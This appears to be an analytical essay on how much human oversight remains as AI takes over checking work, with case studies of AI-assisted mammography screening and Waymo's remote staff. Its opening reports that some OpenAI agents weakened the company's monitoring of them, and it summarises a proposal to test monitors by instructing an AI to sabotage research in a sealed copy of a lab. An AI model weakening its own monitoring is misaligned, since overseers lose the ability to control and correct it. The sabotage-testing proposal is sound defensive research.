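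The workload at OpenAI is growing quickly. In mid-August its research organisation ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, and in October the average was 5.7 per researcher. A researcher who reviews for two hours a day had nearly five minutes for each hour of agent work in August and under three in October. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Emberson, finds even faster growth in the value of agent use at list prices. But spending doesn't measure the amount of output to review, and an expensive model may produce less that needs correcting.

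More capable agents can also increase the demand for oversight by interfering with it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. Chan and colleagues propose counting such incidents, because a monitoring system that looks adequate as designed provides less oversight if the agents it monitors can change it.

Their definition of oversight includes understanding as well as control. If AI reviewers caught every error but no person could follow the research, the laboratory would get the benefits of checking that appear in an economic model, but the people in charge might be unable to tell whether the research was still heading in the direction they wanted. This is a reason to keep people informed even when they don't improve accuracy.

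### How reliable is reliable enough?

Agents can already choose between experiments, run a project and watch a training run. Whether a laboratory should rely on them depends partly on the job, because the same success rate can be good enough for one and far too low for another. Suppose an agent catches a fault in a training run 79 per cent of the time it checks. If the fault stays visible and the checks are independent, two checks catch 96 per cent of faults and three catch 99 per cent. But if ten decisions in a row all have to be right, an agent that gets each one right 79 per cent of the time succeeds in fewer than one case in ten.

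A higher standard also shortens the tasks that agents can do alone. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the blogger Naam (2026) cites an extrapolation from benchmarks in which leading AI completes 26.7-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. He calculates that this is 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's real work, which puts that estimate at about 12 minutes. He also addresses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, no person or machine could succeed at 80 per cent. Benchmarks contain fewer impossible tasks, which is one reason to expect them to give longer times. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast progress but also growing difficulty in measuring it.

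The cost of mistakes determines how much reliability is worth paying for. Suppose a training run develops a fault once every 100 hours. An AI monitor misses 21 per cent of faults and costs almost nothing to run, while a person misses 5 per cent and costs £40 an hour. If a missed fault wastes £10,000 of computing, the AI is cheaper, costing £21 an hour in missed faults against £45 in wages and missed faults for the person. If a missed fault wastes £100,000, the person is cheaper, at £90 an hour against £210. They cost the same when a missed fault wastes £25,000. A laboratory could therefore sensibly use agents to watch its small experiments and people to watch its largest runs, even though the agents miss the same share of faults in both.

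Laboratories would have to test their overseers to find the miss rates. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed-off copy of the laboratory's systems and recording how often the existing checks catch it. They rate the feasibility as low to moderate because the copy has to be realistic. A high catch rate also wouldn't show how often agents misbehave unprompted. They also propose that companies keep lists of the actions agents may take without human approval. An economist could use such a list to see where a laboratory already relies on AI to oversee AI, which success rates alone don't show.

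## Mammography and driverless cars: software takes over part of the checking

Errors in AI research can stay hidden for a long time because nobody has the right answer to compare them with, but mistakes in breast screening and driving are usually discovered. A tumour that screening missed keeps growing until a doctor finds it, and a driving error at a junction may cause a collision. Both fields have also relied on a person whose main job was checking, and both have started to give part of that job to software.

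In breast screening, a second radiologist acts as the checker. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and Germany requires two independent readers. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that a shortage of experienced readers makes double reading hard to sustain. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as reading hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Similar repetition made Anthropic's testers less vigilant. Even with two readers, the German programme detected only 70 to 72 per cent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

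### One reader or two

The Swedish randomised trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which scans need a second reader. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 took part. For about half of them, AI scored the scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. The other women had the usual two readers and no AI.

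The researchers published three analyses. The first covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work, reports that the higher detection rate with AI in that analysis just missed statistical significance. The second found 29 per cent more cancers with AI, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The third, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The table also draws on an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and a summary by epocrates.

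| Measure | AI decides on one reader or two | Always two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, first analysis | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, second analysis | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests, first analysis | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer, first analysis | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
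| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent less reading in the AI group. If double reading means two readings per woman, they did about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200, so roughly one woman in eight had a second reader. The saving can't exceed 50 per cent while a person reads every scan, and the trial came close to that limit. Radiologists also found more cancers per 1,000 readings, about 5.7 compared with 2.5 under double reading.

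We can't tell from the trial how much of this comes from sending the second reader to the riskiest scans and how much from the marks on the images, because the AI group had both. The difference matters for the economic models because choosing which scans need a second look replaces part of the human checking, while marking the images helps the radiologist who remains.

### What the extra cancers were

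The AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. According to the published rates, two radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, which was 73.8 per cent of the total, so another 1.77 per 1,000 appeared later. The same calculation gives 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 94 women against 82, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The trial did establish that AI-supported screening is no worse, which was its aim.

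Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than in the comparison group, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. The other 1.2 hadn't come to light in the comparison group by the end of the follow-up. Some of those would have been found at the next screening, so finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused any harm. The expert panel favours early detection as the explanation because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, though harmless tumours would also be small. Finding harmless cancers would raise sensitivity too, so the rise from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent doesn't show which explanation is right.

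People kept most of the other work. A radiologist read every scan and decided whether to recall the woman, and doctors did the follow-up tests. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, says the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload so that they can do other clinical work. Accountability also stayed largely where it was, presumably with the radiologists and the screening programme, because the software only supported their decisions.

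### Scans that nobody reads

The next step would be to let software clear low-risk scans without a human reader. MASAI didn't test this, but its figures can be used to estimate how much reading it would save and how good the software would have to be. If the software cleared the lowest-scoring half of the scans, the number of readings by radiologists would fall from 112 per 100 women to 62, which is 69 per cent below the number under double reading.

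Screening in the AI group found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women than double reading did. If clearing half the scans automatically caused the programme to miss fewer than 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, it would still find more than two radiologists do. Patients might reasonably reject that standard, since a hospital that already uses AI with one reader would miss cancers it now finds. Estimating that loss requires knowing how many cancers single readers caught in scans with low scores. If they caught very few, their reading of those scans added little.

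Some indirect evidence suggests that software can detect cancers that radiologists miss. The study of AI as a third reader reports that Transpara, a commercial program, correctly classifies most of the cancers found at screening and about half of the interval cancers, which occur in women whom radiologists had passed as healthy. Some of those tumours may have been visible only in hindsight. The program still misses the other half, and it might also miss some cancers that a radiologist would have seen.

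A hospital can also use AI to add checking. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. A high risk score sent the scan to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had passed it. The three readers together did better than the usual two, but this saved no reading time. A hospital can use a better checker to improve accuracy or to reduce staff, so the checker's quality doesn't by itself determine how much human oversight remains.

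Removing the last human reader would also change who is responsible for a missed cancer. A patient would have no radiologist's reading to dispute, so the screening programme or the software company would have to accept responsibility, and perhaps insure against it.

### From a driver in each car to advisers for many

California issues separate permits for self-driving cars with and without a safety driver. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0002* (2024) dates the company's first permit, with a safety driver, to July 2019. Waymo received a pilot permit for driverless rides in November 2022 and a deployment permit in August 2023. Before December 2022, driverless passenger services in the state averaged under 10,000 miles a quarter, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides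 Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that Waymo alone drove 33.3 million miles there in the third quarter of 2026, though nearly half of those miles were without a passenger.

Unlike a safety driver, who watches one car all the time, Waymo's remote staff don't watch any car continuously. A car sends them a request when its software is uncertain what to do. An available agent answers, usually within seconds, and then waits for the next request from any car. Passengers still direct the car by choosing its destination, but that takes only a few seconds.

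Companies differ in what they let remote staff do. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that remote staff at Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, can only give advice. If a truck's request goes unanswered, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Letters from six other companies accompany that response. May Mobility's staff can suggest driving choices or approve ones the vehicle proposes. Tesla's staff can take over the car as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said it had never used it outside training.

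Motional's letter shows how such work can shrink. In 2022 about 90 per cent of the company's remote sessions dealt with unusual stationary obstacles, but by early 2026 only about 6 per cent did, because the cars had become better at changing lanes and steering around obstacles. These percentages don't show how far the total number of sessions fell, since other kinds may have increased. Motional uses the paths its staff approve as training data. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb described this process, in which human decisions become data and then predictions.

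### Human minutes per hour of driving

Waymo's *Advice not control* gives the clearest staffing figures. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio overstates how many active cars each agent covers, because many of the cars are parked or charging. Waymo also reports that the fleet drives over four million miles a week, an average of about 23,800 each hour. Seventy agents supply 4,200 minutes of work an hour, so each mile takes about 11 seconds of staff time.

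To convert this into minutes per hour of driving, we need the average speed. Waymo doesn't give it, so the table shows results for three possible speeds. It also includes an earlier Chinese rule that let one remote operator cover about three cars. Human Progress says regulators have since loosened that rule.

| Arrangement | Moving cars per person | Human minutes per hour of driving |
|---|---|---|
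| Safety driver in each car | 1 | 60 |
| One remote operator for three cars | 3 | 20 |
| Waymo, if cars average 15 miles an hour | 23 | 2.6 |
| Waymo, if cars average 20 miles an hour | 17 | 3.5 |
| Waymo, if cars average 25 miles an hour | 14 | 4.4 |

Moving from safety drivers to remote staff therefore cut this part of the human time by more than 90 per cent. The estimate counts all of the agents' time on duty, including waiting. It leaves out the people who clean, charge and repair the cars or talk to passengers, and Waymo says remote agents are a small part of its support staff. A law imposing China's old ratio in California would raise the time from about 3.5 minutes to 20. *SB 1246*, a California bill backed by the union SEIU, proposes requirements for remote assistants.

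It is harder to find out how often the cars ask for help. All seven companies refused to tell US Senator Edward J. Markey, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. But Hubbard found 161,824 stops with remote assistance in Waymo's filings for the third quarter, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. At 20 miles an hour, that is about one every ten hours of driving. California requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without help. If Hubbard's figure counts only those stops, cars ask for help much more often than once every ten hours.

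Combining the two sources gives about 36 minutes of agents' time on duty for each reported stop. This estimate is rough because the staffing figure is worldwide and several months older. A typical exchange lasts seconds, so agents must spend most of their time on shorter requests or waiting.

Waymo told the senator that requests per mile had fallen over time and would keep falling. But the rate of stops in California stayed the same from the second quarter to the third, while mileage rose 18 per cent. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend. The trend matters for the economic models because the remote workforce has to grow as fast as the service if each mile keeps needing the same amount of help, whereas a few dozen people could eventually cover an enormous fleet if the need keeps falling.

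### When every car asks at once

A staffing ratio based on average demand can fail when something affects all the cars at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the state's regulator in a filing that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. At about 5 pm these requests rose well above their normal level, replies slowed, and some cars waited at the junctions. Waymo suspended the service an hour later.

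Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and some were unrelated to dark signals. But San Francisco reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

Such a system can overload quickly. Suppose 500 cars each reach a dark traffic signal every two minutes and ask for help, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer each request. The 15,000 requests an hour would keep 125 agents constantly busy, but Waymo has about 70 on duty worldwide.

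Waymo responded by adding a way to mark an area as having a blackout. With that context, the cars request human confirmation less often. They could already handle most dark signals, so the human check was itself the bottleneck, as in the models where oversight is fixed. Waymo removed many of these checks, which Jones and Tonetti's fixed list of tasks doesn't allow for.

### Mistakes the car doesn't notice

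Waymo's safety record is strong overall. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, its cars were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injuries and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. In California, its rate of all collisions, including minor ones, fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest in the seven quarters that Hubbard compares.

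Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so results from past miles may not apply to the current version. The figures also measure the cars together with their remote staff, so crediting the software alone would be wrong.

The failures are informative because of what remote staff could have done about them. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. After similar incidents earlier in the year, it had paused freeway rides for more than two months. Later in November, it recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and hadn't stayed stopped for police hand signals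 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Remote agents can help only if the car requests help. That is enough in Ide and Talamàs's model, where the AI always detects when it is stuck. But a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one detects no problem to report, so adding more agents wouldn't help. The scoring in MASAI has the same weakness. If the software gives a dangerous tumour a low score, one reader checks the scan instead of two. In both systems software determines what people check, and its worst mistakes are those it makes with high confidence.

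Other people caught the freeway errors. Regulators reviewed the incidents and withdrew permission, and Waymo's engineers have to correct the software. The amount of this kind of checking grows slowly with the number of miles, because one correction applies to every car. It also happens after the error, so it suits errors that are rarely fatal the first time.

### Does adding a person help?

Sometimes the person makes things worse. The senator's report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote worker gave the car wrong information. The car followed the bad advice, although Waymo says its cars can reject it.

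Whether a remote agent's advice helps a driverless car depends on how often the car would be right without it. Suppose the agent is right 95 per cent of the time. If the car would be right in only 80 per cent of the situations where it requests help, following the agent cuts errors from 20 per cent to 5. If the car improves until it would be right in 99 per cent of them, following the same agent raises errors from 1 per cent to 5. So as the car improves, it has to request help less often or give the agent's answer less weight.

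Experiments have found a similar pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 studies published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Those studies used older systems, so the average is weak evidence about today's models. But if AI has overtaken people at more tasks since then, the pattern suggests that adding a person now hurts more often.

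Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. An AI's recommendation helps a person to the extent that it contains information she doesn't already have, but she may combine it badly with what she knows. A common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose 1 woman in 100 has cancer, and a shadow on the scan multiplies the odds of cancer by five. The true probability is then about 5 per cent. If the AI raises its estimate because of the same shadow, and the radiologist treats this as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by five again and gets about 20 per cent. She might then recall a healthy woman.

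In the model, the best arrangement as AI improves depends on how much its information overlaps with the person's. If the overlap is small, the person and AI together do best at first, and AI alone does best later. If the overlap is large, the combination never does best, so it makes sense to switch directly from the person alone to AI alone. AI alone eventually does best in every case, but this assumes that people never get better at using AI. Training radiologists to discount evidence they have already seen would delay full automation.

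Neither field has yet tested in practice whether the remaining people improve the result. MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, and Waymo compares its cars and remote staff with ordinary drivers. Both comparisons show that people and AI together can do better than people alone. To measure what the people add, researchers would need a group of scans that only software reads, or cars that drive without remote help.

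### Clear outcomes, many cases and slow permits

Screening and driving have three features that make it easier to replace human checkers safely. The first is that outcomes become clear. A biopsy or a later diagnosis shows whether the reader was right, and a collision leaves a record. Much other oversight, such as choosing a research topic, has no such clear outcome. Even in screening the outcomes are not fully clear, because nobody can tell which of the extra cancers found would have stayed harmless.

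Both fields also have huge numbers of similar cases, which they need because serious errors are rare. The MASAI trial followed more than 100,000 women, and that was still too few to establish whether a 12 per cent fall in interval cancers was real. A law firm might want to know whether software misses expensive mistakes more often than its reviewers do. If such mistakes occur in two contracts per 1,000, the firm would face the same difficulty with far fewer cases to study. It could plant errors in contracts to get an answer sooner.

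Finally, regulators allowed the change in steps and could reverse each one. Waymo got its driverless deployment permit four years after its first California permit and began carrying passengers on freeways two years later, but it has since lost permission to do so. In screening, a programme can keep one reader on every scan while it collects evidence about low-risk scans. Most firms need no permit to stop reviewing an AI's code or contracts, so they can move much faster than hospitals and car companies, but they may not have the evidence to know whether they should.
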